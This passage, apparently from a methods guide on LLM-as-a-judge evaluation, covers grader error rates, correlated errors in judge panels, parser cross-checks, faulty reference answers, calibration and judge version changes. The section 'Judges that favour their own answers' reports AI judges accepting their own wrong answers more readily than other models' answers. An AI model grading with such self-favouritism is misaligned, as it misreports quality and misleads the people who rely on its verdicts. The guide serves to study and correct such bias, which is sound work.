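The judges in VIABLE had to name the type of failure and could give two guesses. GPT-5.4 named the right one in 52.6% of responses with a single failure, and the best open-source judge in 24.6%. Guessing at random would give 16.7%. A judge can notice a failure and give it the wrong name, so these percentages are not detection rates. The hardest failures included leaving out important evidence and contradicting an earlier statement. In a separate test with pairs of responses, GPT-5.4 preferred the original in both orders 65.4% of the time and the faulty response in both orders about 21% of the time.

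### Why detection rates differ from specificity

A judge's detection rate for inserted errors can be higher or lower than its specificity on a model's own wrong answers, partly because the mix of errors differs. In a text-only medical test, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) measured how well judges separated altered from unaltered versions, with scores of 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong doses, units, codes and patient identifiers, but 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence.

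Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong values and 50% of omissions. Its specificity is 72.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 90.5% for a model whose real errors are 90% wrong values and 10% omissions. The evaluator could reweight the test results to match the model's real mix of errors, but measuring that mix takes human labels.

Inserted errors can also differ from natural ones of the same type. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 insertions did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, which could make them easier to detect.

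Generated errors that look natural may still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged 83.7% of 196 generated faulty programs to be students' work. But the generated errors were mostly clean, single mistakes, 46.4% of them in the logic of a condition. The students' errors were more varied, and 28.3% fitted none of the named categories.

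Inserted errors may also be easier to catch because of the questions they come from. An inserted error starts from a question that some model answered correctly, while natural errors are concentrated on questions that are hard for models and may be hard for the judge too. The judges tested by Cai and colleagues rejected deliberately wrong answers to easy questions at about twice the rate at which they rejected a capable model's real mistakes, though the two sets of questions were different.

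The bias can also go the other way. The reviewers of FOCUS removed obvious errors, which a model might well make in practice. Zhao and colleagues, however, expect natural failures to be subtler and more entangled than the ones they inserted. An evaluator can therefore use inserted errors to find blind spots or compare two judge prompts, but should not use the detection rate as q0 when correcting a score.

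### Re-grading with another judge or a panel

To compare two judges, the evaluator gives both the same answers, references and instructions, then reads the cases where they disagree. Under a fixed grading standard, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so the judges' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The two judges that Ye and colleagues used disagreed on 10.5% of answers, so their average error rate was at least 5.25%. It could be higher, because the comparison misses answers that both judges grade wrongly.

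The number of answers that every judge gets wrong depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of answers (0.1³ = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of the answers mislead all three judges, perhaps because of a detail that they all misread. For a total error rate of 10%, each judge must then be wrong on 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the other answers. The table gives expected counts per 1,000 answers, rounded.

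| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges right | 729 | 808 |
| One judge wrong | 243 | 135 |
| Two judges wrong | 27 | 7 |
| All three judges wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Majority verdict wrong | 28 | 58 |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 5.8% |

When the judges share errors, they all agree on 86% of answers instead of 73%, but their majority verdict is wrong twice as often. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would therefore choose the worse panel.

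Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a real panel holds. Nine language models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the correlation between each pair of judges, and converted the average correlation φ into a number of effective votes:

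effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar judges an evaluator adds, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. (The correlation in the three-judge example is 0.47, so its shared errors are not much more extreme than those Kohli found.)

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best.

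Choosing judges from different developers helped little, and the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges were all from different developers. Asking judges for reasoning before the verdict slightly increased the correlation. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

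Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges with quite different designs shared errors. They tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Three ordinary language models judged the same texts against the same criteria.

The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, or 84 errors per model. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on Jev's errors and repeated its wrong answer in 242 of them (96.0%), compared with about 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, they repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and combining their verdicts did not significantly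 improve on the most accurate judge.

Some of this may be due to the labels. The human raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. They may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. If so, the judges all lacked the same rule, and a better prompt could supply it.

A reference answer removes many of the errors that judges share, at least when the reference is correct. Zhou and Lin (2026, *JuryProbe*) had three small language models judge factual claims with inserted errors. They counted only errors that GPT-4o had caught, to leave out the hardest ones. Without a reference, all three judges accepted the same 15.9% of claims with a wrong number and the same 3.1% of claims with a wrong name. If their errors were independent, these rates would be about 3 and 18 times lower, respectively. With a trusted reference,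 the three never all accepted the same false claim.

References did not help with every kind of error. The judges' majority vote accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory claims without a reference and 13.8% with one. The judges may have focused on matching each claim to the reference and paid less attention to whether the claim itself made sense.

When a panel of judges grades against the same faulty reference answer, it can unanimously reject a correct response. Agreement between judges shows that a verdict does not depend on one model's quirks, but the verdict can still be wrong. A random sample of unanimous verdicts therefore needs human checking, just as a single judge's verdicts do.

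### Re-grading with a parser

A parser is a program that extracts an answer by fixed rules. Its mistakes come mostly from formatting, so it is less likely than a second AI model to make the same mistakes as the judge. Agreement between a judge and a parser is therefore better evidence that a grade is correct than agreement between two judges, although both kinds of agreement still depend on the reference answer.

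This check compares the judge's grades with those of a rule-based script. It works for answers with a fixed form, such as option letters, numbers and dates. The evaluator grades each answer with both methods, puts answers the script can't read in a separate group, and counts the disagreements for each tested model.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, did this for MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions designed to require the image. They tested InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano. GPT-4o-mini judged which option each response had chosen. The parser accepted a letter on its own, a letter followed by punctuation at the start of the response, or a letter after the word "answer" or "option". It treated everything else as no answer.

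The judge and the parser scored 229 model–item pairs differently, all from gpt-5-nano, which often answered in prose. For the other two models, the judge and the parser always agreed, so using the judge did not change any scores.

The prose answers may not explain all 229 disagreements. The parser could not read 154 of gpt-5-nano's answers in the normal run, which leaves at least 75 unexplained. These may come from a separate run with the images removed, where 67.5% of the model's answers were unreadable. Nobody labelled the disputed answers, so the comparison does not show how often the judge was right, though the judge should be better than a parser at reading prose.

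The researchers used the run without images to look for questions on which the image made no difference. By the judge's scores, the three models' average accuracy was identical with and without the image on 20.2% of questions. Shuffling the image-free results among the questions gave 17.0%, so the observed share was 3.2 points above chance. The parser's scores gave a similar share, 19.8%, but moved 122 questions to a different category. An evaluator who plans to use the verdicts on individual questions should therefore compare those as well as the totals.

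A parser must also suit the question format. This one looked for option letters, so it could not read any of the answers on a benchmark of 951 yes/no questions. For free-form answers, a parser amounts to string matching, and many of its disagreements with the judge will be over correct answers worded differently from the reference.

### Questions on which models agree against the reference

If several models give the same answer but the reference differs, the reference may be wrong. The evaluator collects the models' raw answers, leaves out unreadable ones, and lists the questions where the remaining answers all match each other but not the reference.

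Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 such questions in MMStar, 8.9% of the benchmark. All three models gave a readable answer on 117 of them, and only two did on the other 17. The share was 11.6% for questions about the overall image and 14.4% for questions about fine details, but 4.4% to 6.8% for mathematics and reasoning.

These questions are candidates for review, not proven reference errors, because models often make the same mistake. When two of the three models both disagreed with the reference, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time. That fell to 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions. Perhaps a fairer comparison is the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options the reference counts as wrong. Faulty references probably explain some of the agreement, since models that know the right answer will agree on it.

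Other studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text-only test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) estimated that 17 VLMs amounted to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters on three visual question answering benchmarks. On 1.5–6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right.

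A made-up example shows why the list is still useful. Suppose 60 of 1,500 references are wrong, and all three models give the true answer on 45 of those questions. Suppose the models also share a wrong answer on 6% of the other 1,440 questions, or about 86. The list has 131 questions, of which 34% have a wrong reference, compared with 4% in the whole benchmark. Reviewers would find 45 of the 60 wrong references by checking less than a tenth of the benchmark. Replacing the references with the models' answers without review would fix those 45 but also introduce errors into 86 references that were correct.

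The remaining 15 faults would not appear on the list. The check misses a wrong reference when the models disagree with each other, or when one of them gives the same wrong answer as the reference. It is also much less informative for yes/no questions, where all models that contradict the reference must give the same answer.

On free-form benchmarks, the evaluator first has to group answers that mean the same thing, or small differences in wording will hide the agreement. The list will then also include some grading errors. For example, if three models answer "Air France" and the reference is "Airfrance", the answers match the reference in meaning, so marking them wrong is a grading error. People can settle each case with the labelling protocol described earlier.

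The check also depends on keeping the models' original answers. An early version of the program by Degtiarev and colleagues sometimes recorded the reference answer as the model's answer. That mistake reduced the list from 134 questions to 12.

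## Comparing models and reporting results

People mostly use benchmark scores to decide which of two models is better. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts 92% of the correct answers from both. B writes longer explanations, which lead the judge to accept more of its wrong answers. Specificity is 85% for A but 70% for B, so the reported scores are

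A: 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 76.6%

B: 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 79.6%.

B scores 3 points higher, although the models are equally accurate. A would need a true accuracy of 83.9% to match B's score. The difference in specificity is realistic for a judge without a reference answer, since supporting explanations lowered specificity by about 13 points in tests by Cai and colleagues.

Testing the models on more questions makes a false lead more convincing. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.6 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent, so a careful reader would not trust B's lead. With 10,000 questions, the margin is 1.1 points and the lead looks reliable.

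If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the better model still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks by the factor q0 + q1 − 1. With the judge in the running example, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.9. Detecting it takes nearly twice as many questions as it would with perfect grading. When the error rates differ, the reported gap is

p_B − p_A = (q0 + q1 − 1)(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B Δq1 − (1 − θ_B) Δq0,

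where q0 and q1 are the judge's rates for A, and Δq1 and Δq0 are its rates for B minus its rates for A. The last two terms can outweigh the true gap and reverse it. For strong models, differences in sensitivity matter most. At a true accuracy of 95%, losing 15 points of specificity raises a model's score by only 0.75 points, while losing 5 points of sensitivity lowers it by 4.75.

Grader error reversed the order of two runs of the same model in *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 questions about tiny details in crowded images. A program compares each answer with the reference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sees the image and the reference, grades the answers that don't match. The runs scored 55.3% and 53.0% with this grader, but 52.3% and 53.0% when people re-graded every answer. The published percentages imply that the grader wrongly accepted nine answers in the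 first run, and wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected three in the second. Since both runs used the same model, the difference is probably chance, but a leaderboard would have shown a 2.3-point lead.

### One calibration set for several models

Correcting the scores doesn't remove a false lead if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to both models. With the judge's error rates on A, B's corrected score is (0.796 − 0.15)/0.77, or 83.9%, while A's is 80%. The correction increases the false lead from 3.0 to 3.9 points.

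James Fiedler tested this practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives the true accuracies. The judges saw each model's reasoning, but not its final answer or a reference answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared design used labels only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an older model with existing labels and Gemma were a new one. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. "Separate" means each model had its own labels. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many labels as the other two methods.

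| Subject | True gap | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | Tuned PPI, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
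| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying the judge's rates for Qwen to Gemma gave an estimated accuracy of 24.4%, but Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. In law, the gap between the raw scores was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overstated both models' accuracy by similar amounts.

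Tuned PPI with separate labels was the most reliable method, although it overshot in biology. Much of the overshoot seems to be due to chance in the random split. The published error rates are consistent with Gemma answering 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen answering 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions.

Fiedler also derives the bias that the shared correction adds to the second model's score:

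bias = [θ Δq1 − (1 − θ) Δq0] / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Here θ is the second model's true accuracy, Δq1 and Δq0 are its rates minus the shared ones, and the divisor uses the shared rates. A weak judge makes the divisor smaller, which magnifies any mismatch in the rates. The divisor was 0.38 in biology and 0.77 in the running example, so a good reference-based judge should magnify the mismatch less. In simulations where one model's divisor was 0.3 and the other's was as high as 0.6, the shared correction eventually did worse than the raw scores.

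### Testing whether models can share calibration

Fiedler proposes comparing q0 + q1 − 1 between models and treating a clear difference as a warning. The test detected the problem in biology but missed it in engineering, where the interval for the difference (−0.245 to +0.038) included zero. Specificity there was clearly lower for Gemma, by 15.9 points, but slightly higher sensitivity partly offset this in the sum. Comparing the two rates separately is safer, because opposite differences cancel in the sum but add up in the bias. If sensitivity is 10 points higher for one model and specificity is 10 points lower, the sum doesn't change, but with a divisor of 0.77 the corrected score is 13 points too high.

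A test may find no difference because it has too few labels. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 85% and 70% specificity requires about 118 incorrect answers from each model. At a true accuracy of 80%, that means labeling about 590 randomly chosen answers per model. Sensitivity must be estimated even more precisely, because it affects the corrected score more.

Those labels are usually more useful for comparing the models directly. Re-grading 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each model estimates the true gap on the 1,000 questions with a margin of about 5 points. A margin of 3 points takes about 385 labels per model. Questions on which both models give the same answer can't contribute to the gap, because the models are either both right or both wrong, so an evaluator can draw the sample from questions where their answers differ.

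Sharing is easier to defend when the judge is very accurate and the models make similar mistakes. The implied specificity was 92–94% in five of the six audited runs of *VisualNeedle* and 98% in the other. Even these differences could change the order of close competitors. Separate labels are necessary when the lead is small, when one model writes much longer answers, or when one of the models is related to the judge.

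### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may give its own answers higher marks because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with human scores and counts as favouritism only the part that quality does not explain. In correct/incorrect grading, a judge that favours its own answers has higher sensitivity or lower specificity on them than on other models' answers.

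*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured grader error on questions about medical images. Six open-weight VLMs judged one another's wrong answers without reference answers, producing 122,364 verdicts. The prompt did not reveal which model had written an answer. The analysis adjusted for each judge's general leniency and for how easily other judges accepted each model's errors.

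All six judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3 and about 90% at 8.5.

In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, judges accepted their own answers more often, by an average of 17.6 points when the answers were wrong and 10.5 points when they were right. At those averages, a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly would raise its own score by about 12 points. Some of this increase may come from shared blind spots.

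Giving the judge a reference answer probably prevents much of its bias towards its own answers. In *VisualNeedle*, the Gemini 3.1 Pro judge scored its own two runs 3.0 and 0.0 points too high, two other Gemini models 3.7 and 4.0 points too high, and two Doubao models 4.0 and 4.7 points too high. These results show no sign that the judge favours itself or its family, though six runs would not reveal a small effect. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), open VLMs that graded their own conversations about images gained an average of 2.6 points after adjustment for ability and leniency. The smallest model gained 12.9 points.

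The most direct evidence about VLM families comes from image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs score their own and one another's captions for 4,500 images, with and without human-written reference captions. They standardized the 1.3 million scores to separate favouritism from caption quality and judge strictness. Every model favoured its own captions in both settings.

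Four models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another, with positive preference scores in 9 of the 12 pairings. This is weak evidence, since about six would be positive by chance. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training data or design. A weighted panel of five VLMs removed nearly all the self-preference and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did alone. Koyama and colleagues did not test question answering, so the family effect may not apply to that task.

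### When the judge's version changes

Video question answering had a well-documented problem with judge versions in 2023 and 2024. Many papers used the judge "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that OpenAI repeatedly pointed to newer models. Wu (2024), in *FreeVA*, graded one video system with several versions:

| Judge version | MSVD-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 82.4% | 59.1% |
| June 2023 | 71.8% | 54.5% |
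| January 2024 | 74.4% | 51.6% |

The last change of grader version raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, so no fixed adjustment could make old and new results comparable. VaQuitA, a rival system, scored 74.6% on MSVD-QA with the March version, which is higher than *FreeVA*'s 71.8% with the June version. But when the March version graded both, *FreeVA* led by almost 8 points. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) found that the ranking stayed consistent as long as the same version graded every model.

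Current judges still give different absolute scores to the same answers. In *StreamClarify* (2026), three judges graded the same answers to 302 video questions, and the resulting accuracies were 22.5%, 20.5% and 29.1%. The gain from letting the system ask a clarifying question varied less between judges, at 8.3, 10.6 and 8.0 points. That fits the theory, because a judge probably makes similar errors on the same system's answers with and without clarification.

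An upgrade can also make a judge worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. The switch to the new Mistral changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. An average would have hidden this failure. Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 judge calls on a fixed set before switching versions.

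An evaluator who replaces a correct/incorrect judge can reuse the old audit sample, because its human labels describe the answers and so stay valid. The evaluator runs the new judge on the same answers, applies the old sampling weights and recalculates both error rates. Every model in the comparison then needs verdicts from the new judge.

### Sorting failures by cause

Developers often sort a model's reported errors into failures of perception, knowledge and reasoning. Ye and colleagues warn that these errors also include wrong rejections. In the running example, 64 of the 234 reported errors (27%) are wrong rejections. Subtracting 27% from every category would leave each category's share unchanged, so the evaluator needs to know which categories contain the wrong rejections.

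The table uses invented counts. Most of the correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects involve text in the image, such as "Air France", and a person who trusts the grader's verdict would classify these as perception errors.

| Apparent cause | All 234 reported errors | Wrong rejections | 170 real reported errors | With the 30 wrong acceptances added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 131 (56%) | 52 | 79 (46%) | 88 (44%) |
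| Knowledge | 47 (20%) | 4 | 43 (25%) | 50 (25%) |
| Reasoning | 56 (24%) | 8 | 48 (28%) | 62 (31%) |

Without the correction, perception failures appear more than twice as common as reasoning failures, but the ratio among the model's 200 real mistakes is about 1.4 to 1.

An evaluator with only an audit sample assigns causes to the answers that people marked wrong, 73 that the judge rejected and 4 that it accepted. The sampling weights then scale these counts up to the full run. Reclassifying one wrong acceptance would move almost 4 points from one category to another, so the causes of the wrong acceptances are clearer if reported separately. The breakdown of the rejections is also imprecise. If 34 of the 73 are perception failures, the 95% interval for their share is 36% to 58%.

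### A reporting template

This template uses the audit from the running example. The judge's name, the breakdown by answer type and model B's audit are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Model A, 1,000 questions, one answer each |
| Judge | example-judge-2026-10-01, text-only, temperature 0; full prompt in the appendix |
| Grading standard | Same written rules for judge and annotators |
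| Reported score | 76.6% (74.0–79.2%), ignoring judge error |
| Corrected score, these questions | 79.9% (76.7–83.0%), weighted by verdict |
| Corrected score, similar questions | 79.9% (75.8–83.9%) |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 92% (roughly 90–94%) and 85% (roughly 70–93%) |
| Grader's share of reported errors | 27% (19–36%) |
| Wrong acceptances | 4 of 100 audited, about 31 of 766 (12–75) |
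| Reference errors among rejections | 11 of 100 audited, about 26 of 234 (15–44) |
| Audit sample | 100 of 766 accepted and 100 of 234 rejected answers, random within each group; seed published |
| Labelling | Two annotators, unaware of verdict and model; 181 of 200 labels agreed; an expert settled the rest |
| Undecidable answers, unreadable verdicts | 0 and 0 |
| Comparison with model B | Reported gap +3.0 points for B; corrected gap +0.5 (−4.6 to +5.6); separate audit of 200 answers for B |
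| Published data | Answers, references, verdicts and human labels |

The grader's share includes the reference errors. The results by answer type go in a second table:

| Answer type | Answers | Reported score | Correct among audited rejections | Grader's share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates, yes/no | 400 | 83% | 4 of 29 | 14% (5–31%) |
| Text in the image | 300 | 75% | 11 of 32 | 34% (20–52%) |
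| Lists | 100 | 61% | 7 of 17 | 41% (22–64%) |
| Other open answers | 200 | 74% | 5 of 22 | 23% (10–43%) |

There is no corrected score for each type because four wrong acceptances are too few to divide among the types. The audit's intervals are also too wide to show whether lists are harder for this judge than text in the image.

### What published evaluations disclose

*VisualNeedle* comes close to this template. Three reviewers checked 1,800 graded answers, and Chen and colleagues published all four outcomes:

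| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 790 | 61 |
| Grader rejects | 3 | 946 |

Readers can calculate from the audit that the grader has a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 93.9%, and that it caused only 0.3% of the reported errors. Its mistakes are mainly accepting wrong answers. The main results still use the automatic grades. Correcting them with the audit's rates would lower the top score from 56.0% to about 53.4%, and GPT-5.4's score from 31.2% to about 26.9%. The GPT-5.4 correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for that model, because the audit included none of its answers.

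*LF-VideoQA* (2026), a long-video benchmark, names three judges and their reasoning settings, and reports their agreement on 27,875 verdicts, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.78. Readers cannot use those statistics to correct a score. *OVIBench* (2026) compared six candidate judges with human annotations on 415 samples and chose the one with the smallest average error for each metric. That is a sensible way to choose a judge, but average error does not separate leniency from strictness.

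AI labs' own reports can describe grading much more briefly. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the grading of a physics benchmark in one sentence and identifies the judge only as "Gemini". For the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, a Gemini judge compared the answers with official solutions, and outside experts confirmed the gold-medal result. In both cases, a Gemini model graded another Gemini model, so it would be particularly useful to report the judge's version and its error rates on Gemini's answers.
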